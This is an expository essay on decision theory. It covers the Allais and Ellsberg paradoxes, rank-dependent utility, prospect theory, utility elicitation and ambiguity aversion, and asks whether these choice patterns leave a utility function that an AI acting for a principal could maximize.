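# Allais and Ellsberg choices, non-expected-utility risk attitudes, and whether they leave a utility for an AI to maximize

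## Expected utility and the choices that contradict it

Expected utility theory is the standard account of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain, and the usual starting point for thinking about an AI that acts on behalf of a person, called the principal. An AI told to maximize the principal's utility has a rule for insurance, savings, medical treatment and any other choice that involves chance. A utility assigns each outcome a number, higher for outcomes the principal likes better. The expected utility of an option is the average of those numbers, weighted by the probabilities of the outcomes.

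The instruction assumes that the principal has such numbers. Nobody can find them by introspection, so the AI's designers need some other justification for assuming they exist. The usual one is a theorem that the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved in an appendix to the 1947 edition of *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*. According to the theorem, anyone whose choices among gambles obey a few conditions acts as if maximizing the expected value of some utility function. This justification is only as good as the conditions, and since the 1950s two small families of choice problems, one due to the French economist Maurice Allais and the other to the American decision theorist Daniel Ellsberg, have led many thoughtful people to violate them.

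### The four axioms

The theorem is about lotteries, which are lists of outcomes with known probabilities. The notation p ≽ q means that the principal likes lottery p at least as much as lottery q, p ≻ q means that the principal strictly prefers p, and p ~ q means that the principal is indifferent. In the mixture αp + (1 − α)r, the principal plays p with probability α and r otherwise. Textbooks usually list four axioms.

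- Completeness: for any p and q, either p ≽ q or q ≽ p. The principal can compare any two lotteries.
- Transitivity: if p ≽ q and q ≽ r, then p ≽ r.
- Continuity: if p ≻ q ≻ r, then some probability α makes αp + (1 − α)r ~ q. No outcome is so good or so bad that a small enough chance of it cannot be offset.
- Independence: for any r, and any α strictly between 0 and 1, p ≽ q if and only if αp + (1 − α)r ≽ αq + (1 − α)r. Mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, never changes which one the principal prefers.

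The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Descriptive Decision Theory* (2017) quotes von Neumann and Morgenstern themselves calling it "very dubious" whether completeness is an appropriate idealization. Independence has drawn most of the criticism since, but there is a simple argument for it. Suppose a coin toss decides what the principal gets. On heads they get whichever of p or q they picked. On tails they get r whichever they picked, so the tails outcome gives no reason to pick one over the other.

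Independence was not a separate axiom in the 1947 appendix. Mongin (2018), in *The Allais Paradox*, a history of the subject, credits later writers with isolating it. He also points out that most versions of the theory assume, without saying so, that a lottery whose prizes are lotteries is the same as the one-stage lottery obtained by multiplying the probabilities. A half chance of a ticket with a half chance of $100 is then the same as a quarter chance of $100. Few people object to this on paper, but some of the later argument depends on it.

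By the theorem, a principal's preferences satisfy the axioms if and only if there is a function u on outcomes such that p ≽ q exactly when Σ pᵢu(xᵢ) ≥ Σ qᵢu(xᵢ). This u is the principal's von Neumann–Morgenstern utility.

### Building the scale from standard gambles

The proof constructs a utility function, and an AI could in principle do the same by asking its principal questions. Suppose the possible outcomes are nothing, $1 million and $5 million. The AI would assign the worst a utility of 0 and the best a utility of 1. It would then ask what chance of $5 million, with nothing otherwise, would make the principal indifferent between the gamble and $1 million for sure. Decision theorists call this a standard gamble. Continuity guarantees that such a probability exists, and that probability is the utility of $1 million. If the principal says 50%, then u(1M) = 0.5.

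That number determines the value of every other lottery over the three outcomes. Consider a 20% chance of $5 million, a 50% chance of $1 million and a 30% chance of nothing. The principal is indifferent between $1 million and an even chance of $5 million or nothing, so by independence the AI can swap one for the other inside the lottery without changing the lottery's value. The chance of $5 million is then 0.20 + 0.50 × 0.50 = 0.45, and the rest is nothing. The original lottery is therefore exactly as good as a 45% chance of $5 million, and its expected utility is 0.45. On this scale, a lottery's expected utility is the chance of the best outcome that the principal would accept in exchange for it. A principal who prefers a 45% chance of $5 million to a 40% chance must also prefer this lottery to the 40% chance.

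The choice of 0 and 1 for the endpoints was arbitrary. Doubling the utilities gives 0, 1 and 2 for the three outcomes and doesn't change how any lotteries rank. The same is true of any change of the form v = au + b with a greater than zero, and of no other change. Whatever numbers the endpoints get, the standard gamble puts $1 million halfway between them. Celsius and Fahrenheit likewise have different zeros and degrees of different sizes, but they agree on whether one day's temperature is halfway between two others.

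A scale of this kind is cardinal, meaning that it is fixed except for its zero and unit, so ratios of differences are meaningful. An ordinal scale records only the order of outcomes, which is not enough for choice under risk. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker who faces a 60% chance of rain. Suppose getting wet has utility 0, staying dry but carrying an umbrella has 5, and staying dry with free hands has 10. Taking the umbrella then has an expected utility of 5, and leaving it has 0.4 × 10 = 4. If the utilities are instead 2, 4 and 8, the order is the same, but taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 4 and leaving it has 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, so leaving it is now better. The result changes because the middle outcome was halfway between the worst and the best and is now only a third of the way up. An AI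 that knew only how the walker ranks sure outcomes therefore could not tell the walker whether to take the umbrella.

### Two things called utility

The 0.5 represents the principal's choices among gambles, because the construction used nothing else. It does not show that $1 million is half as good as $5 million, or that the first million adds as much to the principal's life as the next four. Those are claims about strength of preference among certain outcomes, which is not part of the axioms. Von Neumann and Morgenstern acknowledged this, saying they had more or less defined utility as whatever makes the calculation of expectations legitimate.

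Later theorists distinguished this utility more sharply from utility under certainty. Quiggin (2002), in *Expected utility*, recalls that the statistician Leonard Savage warned against confusing it with "the now almost obsolete notion of utility in riskless situations", and that the economist Kenneth Arrow called cardinal utility under certainty "a meaningless concept". The encyclopedia entry *Utility, Von Neumann-Morgenstern* likewise describes the scale as cardinal only for lotteries. Allais disagreed, holding that people do have strengths of preference among sure things and, separately, an attitude to risk.

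Two imaginary principals can give the same answer in the standard gamble for different reasons. One thinks the first million would do as much good as the next four together, and is indifferent to risk as such. The other values every dollar equally, so that $5 million is five times as good as $1 million, but dislikes gambling so much that they would need at least an even chance at $5 million to give up a sure million. Both answer 50%, so both get u(1M) = 0.5. Economists ordinarily treat the two as one phenomenon, a utility that rises ever more slowly with money. In his textbook chapter *Risk*, Wolfgang Schwarz reasonably finds this strange, since additional money could matter less and less even to someone who enjoys risk, and someone who values every dollar equally could still dislike risk.

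An AI choosing among lotteries can ignore this ambiguity as long as the principal obeys the axioms, because the 0.5 predicts both people's choices equally well. The ambiguity matters when the AI uses the number for another purpose, such as dividing up benefits that carry no risk, or when no single number fits the principal's choices among gambles.

### Allais's two pairs

Allais produced such choices in 1952, around the time of a conference on risk in Paris, and published them the next year. The prizes were 100 million and 500 million francs, then worth roughly $285,000 and $1.4 million; most English-language accounts use $1 million and $5 million. The structure is easiest to see as a draw from 100 numbered tickets.

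| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| B | nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
| C | $1 million | $1 million | nothing |
| D | nothing | $5 million | nothing |

The principal chooses once between A and B, and once between C and D. Many people take A and D. A is a certain fortune, and B puts it at slight risk. With either C or D the principal will probably win nothing, so giving up one chance in a hundred for a prize five times as large seems worthwhile. Mongin stresses that Allais meant this as an argument about what he called "the rational man", rather than as a report of the mistakes the "real man" makes. Allais had in mind prudent people who knew the probability calculus.

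No utility function fits A and D together. If the principal maximizes expected utility, choosing A over B means

u(1M) > 0.10u(5M) + 0.89u(1M) + 0.01u(0),

and subtracting 0.89u(1M) from both sides leaves

0.11u(1M) > 0.10u(5M) + 0.01u(0).

Choosing D over C means

0.10u(5M) + 0.90u(0) > 0.11u(1M) + 0.89u(0),

and subtracting 0.89u(0) from both sides leaves

0.10u(5M) + 0.01u(0) > 0.11u(1M),

which is the reverse of the previous result.

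With the endpoints set back to 0 and 1, the choices depend on whether u(1M) is above or below 10/11, about 0.91. The principal who answered 50% in the standard gamble should take B and D. A far more cautious one, with u(1M) = 0.95, should take A and C. A utility that flattens out faster as wealth grows can move a person from B and D to A and C, but it never produces A and D.

The algebra shows that the choices contradict expected utility as a whole, and a further step shows that they violate independence in particular. Let L be a lottery with a 10/11 chance of $5 million and a 1/11 chance of nothing. B is then an 11% chance of playing L and an 89% chance of $1 million, while D is an 11% chance of playing L and an 89% chance of nothing. A and C are the same as B and D, respectively, with $1 million in place of L. Both pairs therefore offer the principal a choice between $1 million and L, and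 they differ only in the prize that has the 89% chance. By independence, that prize should not affect the choice.

Someone who wants to keep independence can dispute several of the argument's assumptions. Mongin observes that the rewriting needs the assumption about two-stage lotteries, since nobody offered the principal a ticket for L. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists two more premises: that people believe the probabilities they hear, and that an outcome consists only of a change in wealth. Philosophers have discussed the last premise most, because winning nothing after turning down a sure million may be a different experience, or even a different outcome, from winning nothing in a long shot.

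### The common-ratio problem

Allais also posed a problem without the common 89 tickets. The principal first chooses between $1 million for sure and the lottery L. The second choice cuts both chances of winning to 11% of what they were, so the sure million becomes C, an 11% chance of $1 million, and L becomes D, a 10% chance of $5 million. Expected utility requires the same ranking in both choices, because the second comparison is the first with both sides multiplied by 0.11 and the same amount, 0.89u(0), added to each. A principal who prefers the sure million to L but D to C therefore violates independence again. Theorists call this the common-ratio problem because the ratio between the two chances of winning is 10 to 11 in both choices.

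This version is more troublesome for an AI trying to measure a utility. Suppose the AI asks what chance of $5 million is as good as $1 million for sure. A principal who prefers the sure million to L will name a figure above 10/11, so u(1M) is above 10/11. Suppose the AI instead asks what chance of $5 million is as good as an 11% chance of $1 million. The same principal, who prefers D to C, will name a figure below 10%, and dividing by 0.11 puts u(1M) below 10/11. Both methods are correct for anyone who obeys the axioms, but for this principal they give different utilities for the same $1 million, and the theorem gives no reason to prefer either.

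### Savage's principle and Ellsberg's urn

Unlike lotteries, most decisions an AI might take for someone don't come with stated probabilities. For example, the chance that a new employer will fold within the year isn't given. Savage extended the theory to such cases in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). In his framework, an act yields an outcome in each possible state of the world. If the principal obeys his axioms, a utility for the outcomes and a probability for the states can both be inferred from the principal's choices.

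Expected utility theory relies heavily on the sure-thing principle, under which states where two options pay the same should not affect the choice between them. Let fAh be the act that pays what f pays if event A occurs and what h pays otherwise. Then fAh ≽ gAh if and only if fAh′ ≽ gAh′, for any h and h′. Savage illustrated the principle with a businessman deciding whether to buy a property before an election. The businessman would buy if he knew one party would win, and would also buy if he knew the other would, so he should buy now.

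If Allais's tickets are treated as states, choosing A and D also violates the sure-thing principle, because the two pairs of options are identical once the column for tickets 12 to 100 is ignored. Savage himself chose A and D when Allais gave him the problem, though he later retracted those choices. The debaters of the 1950s, including Allais, conflated the sure-thing principle with independence, partly because the same choices violate both. Mongin points out that the two are not mathematically equivalent. Independence governs the mixing of lotteries with stated probabilities, whereas the sure-thing principle applies to states that may have no stated probabilities.

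Ellsberg's challenge in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961) concerns this second case. An urn holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone draws one ball at random, and the principal may bet on its colour.

| | Red (30 balls) | Black | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet on red | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| Bet on black | $0 | $100 | $0 |
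| Bet on red or yellow | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| Bet on black or yellow | $0 | $100 | $100 |

The usual choices are red over black, and black or yellow over red or yellow. Yellow pays the same within each pair, so the sure-thing principle directly rules out this combination. The principal seems to want to know the odds. The chance of red is exactly one third and the chance of black or yellow is exactly two thirds, while the chances of winning the other two bets could be anything from poor to excellent.

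If such a principal assigns probability b to black, yellow has probability 2/3 − b, because the two together have probability 2/3. All the bets have the same two payoffs, so an expected-utility maximizer picks the bet more likely to win. Preferring red to black requires 1/3 > b. Preferring black or yellow to red or yellow requires 2/3 > 1/3 + (2/3 − b), which simplifies to b > 1/3. No value of b meets both conditions. Changing the size of the prize or the utility of money does not remove the conflict, because neither appears in the inequalities.

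Ellsberg also described a version with two urns. One holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and the other holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown mix. Most people he asked did not care which colour they bet on, but for either colour they preferred to draw from the urn with the known mix. If these preferences reflected beliefs about probability, people would have to think that red and black were each less than 50% likely in the unknown urn, although one of them must come up. Ellsberg used the term ambiguity for uncertainty about the probabilities themselves, as opposed to risk, where the probabilities are known.

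Ellsberg's choices cause a different problem from Allais's. A principal who chooses A and D gives conflicting answers about utility even when every probability is known. A principal with Ellsberg's preferences may obey all four axioms whenever the probabilities are known, in which case standard gambles still yield a valid von Neumann–Morgenstern utility. Ellsberg continued to assign such utilities to the payoffs in his analysis. But this principal has no single set of probabilities for the AI to average over. Many people choose in both ways.

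### Four possible answers

After seventy years, theorists still disagree about what to make of these choices. Mongin and Baccelli describe regular waves of reappraisal, with verdicts on expected utility ranging from clearly supportive to clearly dismissive. If the choices are errors, like slips in arithmetic, then the principal has a utility that the errors obscure, and the AI should act on the corrected version. If the fault lies in describing outcomes only as sums of money, then a fuller description that includes regret or the loss of a sure thing may restore an ordinary utility. If the attitudes to risk and ambiguity are themselves rational, the AI needs a theory that represents them alongside utility, and it should not correct them. And if people have no settled preference in such cases and make one up when asked, there may be no fact about what they want for the AI to find.

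## Rank-dependent utility and prospect theory

No expected-utility formula fits Allais's choices A and D, but a slightly different formula easily does. The most widely used alternatives to expected utility keep a utility for each outcome and change how the probabilities enter the sum. Daniel Bernoulli had proposed in 1738 that people turn sums of money into utilities before averaging them, and in 1948 Preston and Baratta published experiments suggesting that people do something similar to probabilities. In *Transforming Probabilities Without Violating Stochastic Dominance*, Wakker finds that the obvious way to build this into a theory seems natural at first but is questionable.

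### Weighting each probability separately

The obvious way to accommodate the Allais choices is to replace every probability p in the expected-utility formula with a weight w(p), so that a lottery is worth Σ w(pᵢ)u(xᵢ). *Prospect Theory* (1979), by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, sets out the best known of several 1970s theories of this form. If the weighting function w rises steeply just below certainty, the last 1% that makes option A certain can add a lot to A's value, so the theory allows someone to choose both A and D.

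The weights need not add up to 1, so this rule can rank a worse option above a better one. If w(p) = p² and the utility of nothing is 0, a coin toss that pays $1,000,000 on heads and $1,000,010 on tails has a weight of 0.25 on each outcome. The toss is then worth about half as much as a sure $1,000,000, and by this rule the principal should turn it down. A function that exaggerates small probabilities can instead value a lottery too highly. If w(0.1) = 0.19, a lottery with ten equally likely prizes, all slightly different and all slightly below $1 million, gets a total weight of 1.9. It then ranks above the sure million, although every one of its prizes is smaller.

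Peter Fishburn published this objection in 1978. The choices violate stochastic dominance. One lottery dominates another if it gives at least as good a chance of reaching every level of outcome, and a better chance of reaching some level. Hardly anyone defends picking a dominated lottery, and an AI that picked one for its principal would be wasting money.

Kahneman and Tversky dealt with the problem by adding an editing phase, in which people discard an option that is plainly dominated before they apply the formula. This can make preferences cyclical. Suppose the utilities of nothing, $1 million and $5 million are 0, 1 and 2, and w(p) = p² again. A sure million is worth 1, a 60% chance of $5 million is worth 2 × 0.36 = 0.72, and the coin toss is worth about 0.5. The principal prefers the sure million to the 60% chance and the 60% chance to the toss. But when the choice is between the toss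 and the sure million, the principal discards the sure million as dominated and takes the toss.

### Ranking the outcomes first

John Quiggin proposed a better repair in *A theory of anticipated utility* (1982). He imagined someone whose wage is equally likely to be any amount, to the cent, from $20,000.01 to $21,000, and who also has one chance in 100,000 of a job paying $1 million a year. Any particular wage, such as $20,439.72, has about the same tiny probability as the job. It makes sense for the person to give extra attention to the job, but not to $20,439.72. An outcome's weight should therefore depend on its rank among the possible outcomes as well as on its probability.

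The theory now goes by the name of rank-dependent utility. Rank the outcomes from the worst, x₁, to the best, xₙ, and let Pᵢ be the chance of getting xᵢ or something better. The value of the lottery is

V = u(x₁) + [u(x₂) − u(x₁)]w(P₂) + … + [u(xₙ) − u(xₙ₋₁)]w(Pₙ).

The principal is certain to do at least as well as the worst outcome, so that outcome's utility counts in full. Each increase in utility from one outcome to the next better one is multiplied by w(p), where p is the probability of doing at least as well as the better outcome. The function w is increasing, with w(0) = 0 and w(1) = 1, and if w(p) = p for every p, the formula reduces to expected utility. The philosopher Lara Buchak later defended the same formula as an account of rational choice.

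Under this rule the weight of a single outcome is w(Pᵢ) − w(Pᵢ₊₁), and the weights always sum to 1. The coin toss is now worth the full utility of $1,000,000 plus w(0.5) times the utility of the extra $10, which is more than the sure million, as dominance requires. Dominance holds in general, because improving a lottery raises at least one Pᵢ and lowers none. Quiggin and Wakker (1994), in *The Axiomatic Basis of Anticipated Utility*, fixed mathematical faults in Quiggin's original axioms with a minor change.

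### The example principal

A principal might have utilities of 0, 1 and 2 for nothing, $1 million and $5 million, and the weighting function w(p) = p². Squaring lowers every probability between 0 and 1, so a 50% chance of winning at least a given amount counts as 25%. Option B gives a 99% chance of at least $1 million and a 10% chance of $5 million. Going from nothing to $1 million adds 1 unit of utility, and going from $1 million to $5 million adds another.

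| Option | Rank-dependent value | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0.99² + 0.10² = 0.9901 | 0.99 + 0.10 = 1.09 |
| C | 0.11² = 0.0121 | 0.11 |
| D | 0.10² + 0.10² = 0.02 | 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.20 |

This principal prefers A to B and D to C, which is Allais's pattern, because an extra percentage point of probability adds different amounts of value in the two pairs. Raising the chance of at least $1 million from 99% to 100% adds 1 − 0.9801 = 0.0199, whereas raising it from 10% to 11% adds only 0.0121 − 0.01 = 0.0021. In both pairs, getting the extra point means giving up a 10% chance of receiving $5 million instead of $1 million, which is worth 0.01. The principal therefore chooses the extra point in the first pair, where it adds more than 0.01, but not in the second, where it adds less.

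According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the theory still satisfies a weaker form of independence called ordinal independence. Under this condition, if two lotteries have the same chance of doing no better than a given outcome, the size of that chance should not affect the choice between them. The condition does not link Allais's two pairs, because replacing the common $1 million with nothing changes the chances on which A and B differ. Ticket 1 is the only ticket that wins nothing in B, but it is one of 90 such tickets in D.

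An AI that maximizes the expected value of this principal's utilities picks B, which scores 1.09 against 1 for A, although the principal prefers A. In the second pair the two agree. The principal only slightly prefers A, but the disagreement can be much wider. If offered a 51% chance of $5 million in place of a sure $1 million, the AI accepts, because the gamble scores 1.02 against 1. The principal values that gamble at 2 × 0.51² = 0.52, and would accept it only if the chance of winning were at least about 71%.

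The standard gamble does not help. The principal says a 71% chance of $5 million is as good as a sure million, so the AI records a utility of 0.71 for $1 million on a scale from 0 to 1. The true utility is 0.5. Even with the inflated number, the AI picks B, because B's expected utility is 0.10 + 0.89 × 0.71 = 0.73, compared with 0.71 for the sure million.

### Gains, losses and a reference point

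Tversky and Kahneman (1992) adopted Quiggin's idea in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, applying rank-dependent weights to gains and losses separately, and called the result cumulative prospect theory. In this theory, people evaluate outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point, often the status quo, rather than as levels of final wealth. The theory derives a gain's weight from the chance of doing at least that well, using a function w⁺, and a loss's weight from the chance of doing at least that badly, using another function w⁻.

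Losses also count for more than equal gains, which is what loss aversion means. Tversky and Kahneman used the value function

v(x) = x^α for gains, and v(x) = −λ(−x)^β for losses,

where λ measures loss aversion. For probabilities of gains they used

w⁺(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ),

and for losses the same form with δ in place of γ.

They estimated these numbers from the choices of 25 graduate students at Berkeley and Stanford, each of whom came for three one-hour sessions. A computer displayed a lottery beside seven sure amounts, and the student chose between the lottery and each amount. A second, finer set of amounts then narrowed down the student's certainty equivalent, the sure amount the student valued as much as the lottery. The median estimates were 0.88 for both α and β, 2.25 for λ, 0.61 for γ and 0.69 for δ.

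The raw answers show the pattern without curve fitting. The median student valued a 5% chance of $100 at $14, almost three times its average payoff, and a 95% chance at only $78. For losses the attitudes reversed. Students would pay $8 to escape a 5% chance of losing $100, but only $84 to escape a 95% chance. Of the 25 students, 22 showed the full fourfold pattern. The median student was also loss averse, and would risk $100 on an even chance only if the possible win was at least $202. When Tversky and Kahneman raised all the payoffs in similar problems so that nobody could lose, this two-to-one ratio fell to roughly one to one. Rank-dependent utility has no reference point, so it cannot explain the drop.

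The reference point makes prospect theory awkward for an AI to apply. Tversky and Kahneman acknowledged that there was no formal theory of framing to explain how people settle on a reference point. Someone who expects a $10,000 bonus and receives $6,000 has gained $6,000 or lost $4,000, depending on whether the bonus already felt like theirs, and may take different gambles in the two cases. The AI could not work out which case applied from the utility function alone.

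The measured weighting function also has a different shape from the example principal's.

| Chance of doing at least that well | Weight under p² | Weight under Tversky and Kahneman's median function for gains |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0001 | 0.055 |
| 10% | 0.01 | 0.19 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.42 |
| 90% | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| 99% | 0.98 | 0.91 |

The right-hand column describes an inverse S, which is steep near 0, flat in the middle and steep again near 1. *A Genuine Rank-Dependent Generalization of the Von Neumann-Morgenstern Expected Utility Theorem* (Abdellaoui, 2002) cites six studies that found this shape, with the bend about a third of the way from 0 to 1. People with such a function buy both lottery tickets and insurance. The example principal, whose function underweights small chances of winning most severely, would buy only the insurance.

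The square is easy to calculate with, but it can't produce the common-ratio reversal seen in real choices, because reducing two chances of winning to 11% of their original size multiplies both values by 0.11² and doesn't change their ranking. Tversky and Kahneman's median estimates do produce such reversals. Under them, a sure $3,000 beats an 80% chance of $4,000, yet a 20% chance of $4,000 beats a 25% chance of $3,000. An inverse S doesn't guarantee Allais's original pattern, though. Under the median function for gains, someone would choose both A and D only if the utility of $5 million were between about 1.05 and 1.47 times that of $1 million. With the example principal's ratio of 2, the choices would be B and D.

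These figures are weak evidence about choices involving sums in the millions. The students' lotteries went up to only $400, and Tversky and Kahneman trusted the qualitative pattern more than the estimates, which depend on the formulas they chose to fit.

### Measuring utility when probabilities are distorted

The standard gamble misleads an AI about a rank-dependent principal because the answer mixes the utility of the middle outcome with the weight of the stated probability. In *Eliciting von Neumann-Morgenstern Utilities When Probabilities Are Distorted or Unknown*, Wakker and Deneffe (1996) devised the trade-off method, which uses questions in which the weight cancels out. In one experiment, subjects imagined having one of two diseases, without knowing which, and had to choose between two operations. The common operation gave 5 more years of life to someone with disease 1 and 6 years to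 someone with disease 2. The new operation gave 2 years with disease 1 and Y years with disease 2.

1. The subject names the Y that makes the two operations equally good. Call it x₁. The average answer was 11.3 years.
2. The experimenter puts x₁ in place of the 6 years in the common operation, changes nothing else, and asks for a new Y. This is x₂, on average 17.0 years.
3. Two more rounds give x₃ and x₄, on average 23.1 and 31.5 years.

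In every round the subject accepts the same sacrifice, 2 years in place of 5 if it is disease 1, in return for a gain if it is disease 2. Let s be the weight on disease 2, whatever it may be. The first answer means that

s·u(x₁) + (1 − s)u(2) = s·u(6) + (1 − s)u(5),

which rearranges to

s[u(x₁) − u(6)] = (1 − s)[u(5) − u(2)].

The second answer gives s[u(x₂) − u(x₁)] on the left and the same right-hand side as the first. So the step from x₁ to x₂ is as large in utility as the step from 6 years to x₁, and so are the later steps. We can conclude this without knowing s or even the probability of disease 2. But disease 2 must be the better case in every option so that its weight stays the same, which is why the 2 and the 5 are both below 6.

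This gives five points evenly spaced in utility. If 6 years has utility 0 and x₄ has utility 1, the points between them have utilities of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. The first step was 5.3 years long on average and the last was 8.4, so additional years added less and less utility.

Wakker and Deneffe then gave 20 of the subjects standard gambles over the same outcomes. If these people had maximized expected utility, they would have named chances of 25%, 50% and 75%, but their answers averaged 53.5%, 69.8% and 87.5%. An AI relying on the standard gamble would have given x₁ more than twice the utility it had on the trade-off scale.

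If rank-dependent utility is correct, those answers measure the weighting function, because a chance p of x₄, with 6 years otherwise, has the value w(p). They imply that w(0.535) = 0.25, w(0.698) = 0.5 and w(0.875) = 0.75. The squares of the three probabilities are 0.29, 0.49 and 0.77, so for years of life these subjects were, on average, close to the example principal. But Wakker and Deneffe suspect that having to answer with a probability makes people pay too much attention to the risk, which would explain part of the gap. In their second experiment, with money, the averages were 35.8%, 56.3% and 79.3%, much closer to expected utility.

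The trade-off method is also more demanding than the standard gamble. Each question builds on the previous answer, so an early mistake affects every later answer, and Wakker and Deneffe had to drop 13 of the 54 subjects in the life-years experiment. In later work, Van de Kuilen and Wakker (2009) measure the weighting function by finding its midpoints, without assuming a formula. *Source-dependence of utility and loss aversion*, by Abdellaoui, Bleichrodt and colleagues, extends the trade-off method to losses.

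### A cardinal utility that should not be averaged

Abdellaoui proved that the scale is the only one that fits, which measuring it does not show. The proof is a counterpart to von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem. It keeps completeness, transitivity and a form of continuity, but replaces independence with two weaker conditions, stochastic dominance and probability trade-off consistency. The second condition concerns comparisons between changes in probability. In Allais's problems, the principal gives more weight to raising the chance of at least $1 million from 99% to 100% than to a 10% chance of moving up to $5 million, and more weight to that than to raising the chance of at least $1 million from 10% to 11%. So the first increase matters more to the principal than the last. Consistency requires that no other pair of choices, with other prizes, reveal the opposite order.

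Preferences meet these conditions if and only if some u and w represent them in the rank-dependent formula. To see why there is no second solution, suppose that û and ŵ represent the same preferences. The formula is a sum with one term for each step between neighbouring outcomes. A general result about such sums says that the two versions of each term can differ only by a constant bᵢ and by a positive factor a, which is the same for all of them:

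[û(xᵢ) − û(xᵢ₋₁)]ŵ(p) = a[u(xᵢ) − u(xᵢ₋₁)]w(p) + bᵢ.

At p = 0 both weights are 0, so bᵢ must be 0. At p = 1 both weights are 1, so every step in û equals a times the corresponding step in u. Therefore û has the same shape as u, and ŵ and w are identical. The argument requires at least three outcomes that the principal ranks differently from one another.

The utility is therefore cardinal in the same sense as von Neumann and Morgenstern's, because it is fixed except for its zero and unit. In every rank-dependent representation of the example principal's preferences, the utility of $1 million is exactly halfway between the utilities of nothing and $5 million.

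Rank-dependent utility is in one respect more informative than expected utility. Expected utility gave the same number to the two people who answered 50% in the standard gamble, although one is indifferent to risk and the other values every dollar equally but dislikes gambling. The rank-dependent formula can give the first person a utility of 0.5 for $1 million and undistorted probabilities, and the second a utility of 0.2 and a weight of w(0.5) = 0.2. The trade-off method would tell them apart. Wakker and Deneffe suggest that this method may connect utility under risk with strength of preference, although the evidence still consists entirely of choices between gambles.

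So a person who makes Allais's choices can still have a cardinal utility, but its expected value does not rank lotteries as the person does. To reproduce the ranking, the AI also needs w. Wakker and Deneffe, however, would not have told the AI to use w, because they regarded expected utility as the right standard for decisions. They built their method to supply expected-utility calculations with undistorted utilities, and for the example principal those calculations would lead the AI to recommend B.

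### Theories without a single utility

All of this depends on rank-dependent utility being the right description, and Allais's choices alone cannot establish that because other theories fit them too. Some of those theories do not provide a single utility.

Machina (1982), in *Expected Utility Analysis without the Independence Axiom*, asked how much of the economics built on expected utility would still hold if people violate independence. He assumed only that preferences are smooth, so that a small change in the probabilities makes a small and regular change in the value of a lottery. A smooth function is approximately linear over small changes, and expected utility is linear in the probabilities. Someone with smooth preferences therefore judges small changes to any given lottery approximately as an expected-utility maximizer would, using what Machina called a local utility function. Bardsley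 (1993), in *Local utility functions*, points out that this function does not stay the same under large changes in risk.

The example principal illustrates this, since with three outcomes the rank-dependent formula is smooth. If q is the chance of at least $1 million and r is the chance of $5 million, the value is q² + r². Moving a small amount of probability from nothing to $1 million raises the value at a rate of 2q, and moving it to $5 million instead raises the value at a rate of 2q + 2r. These rates correctly value the prizes for small changes from the option at which they are calculated. At option A, q is 1 and r is 0, so both rates are 2, and $5 million is no better than $1 million because squaring makes a tiny chance of the larger prize negligible. At option D, q and r are both 0.1, so the rates are 0.2 and 0.4, and $1 million is worth half as much as $5 million.

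Machina's approach still supports some general conclusions. For example, if every local utility rises with money, the principal never chooses a dominated lottery. An AI could also use the local utility to make small adjustments, such as slightly raising the deductible on an insurance policy, but it could not use the same numbers for a decision that substantially changes the principal's risks. If the preferences are smooth but not rank-dependent, there may be no overall utility like 0, 1 and 2 underlying the local ones.

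Cautious expected utility more explicitly replaces the single utility function with a set of them. *Cautious Expected Utility and the Certainty Effect* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and Ortoleva, 2015) describes a person who acts as if unsure how to value outcomes. The person calculates a lottery's certainty equivalent under each utility function in the set and values the lottery at the smallest.

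Suppose that on a scale from 0 to 1 the set contains one utility that puts $1 million at 0.5 and another that puts it at 0.95. Option A, a sure million, has a certainty equivalent of $1 million under both, so caution doesn't lower its value. The first utility gives option B an expected value of 0.545, which makes it better than A. The second gives it 0.9455, which makes it slightly worse. The person goes by the second and takes A. Options C and D both involve risk, so caution can reduce the value of either, and with suitable utilities for smaller sums the person takes D. A later paper, *Caution and Reference Effects* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and Ortoleva, 2022), derives loss aversion from the same two ingredients, along with the endowment effect, the tendency to ask more for an object one owns than one would pay to get it.

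The set of utilities is unique in a well-defined sense, so an AI could in principle learn it. But in the example, B is better than A under one utility and not under the other, so an AI that kept only one of them would settle a doubt that the principal had handled with caution.

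## Ambiguity aversion and unknown probabilities

A principal who makes Ellsberg's choices can still have a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility, because that depends only on choices with known odds. When the odds are unknown, the principal has no single probability distribution to average the utility with. Machina and Siniscalchi (2013) call such situations ubiquitous in the real world. Economists have proposed several replacements for the single distribution, and all the main ones leave the utility unchanged.

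### Judging each act by its worst case

The best-known replacement is a set of probabilities. In *Maxmin expected utility with non-unique prior*, Gilboa and Schmeidler (1989) describe a person who calculates an act's expected utility under every probability in a set C and values the act at the lowest result:

V(f) = min over P in C of Σ P(s)u(f(s)),

where f(s) is what act f yields in state s. The person then picks the act with the highest V, which is why theorists call the rule maxmin.

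For bets on Ellsberg's urn, let winning $100 have utility 1 and winning nothing utility 0, so a bet's expected utility is its chance of winning. A principal who takes every mix of black and yellow seriously has a set of probabilities for black, b, running from 0 to 2/3. A principal who is sure that between 20 and 40 of the 90 balls are black has a narrower set, from 2/9 to 4/9.

| Bet | Chance of winning | Worst case, 0 to 60 black balls | Worst case, 20 to 40 black balls |
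|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Black | b | 0 | 0.22 |
| Red or yellow | 1 − b | 0.33 | 0.56 |
| Black or yellow | 2/3 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

Both principals make Ellsberg's choices because the rule uses a low b to judge the bet on black and a high b to judge the bet on red or yellow. No single value of b could produce these choices.

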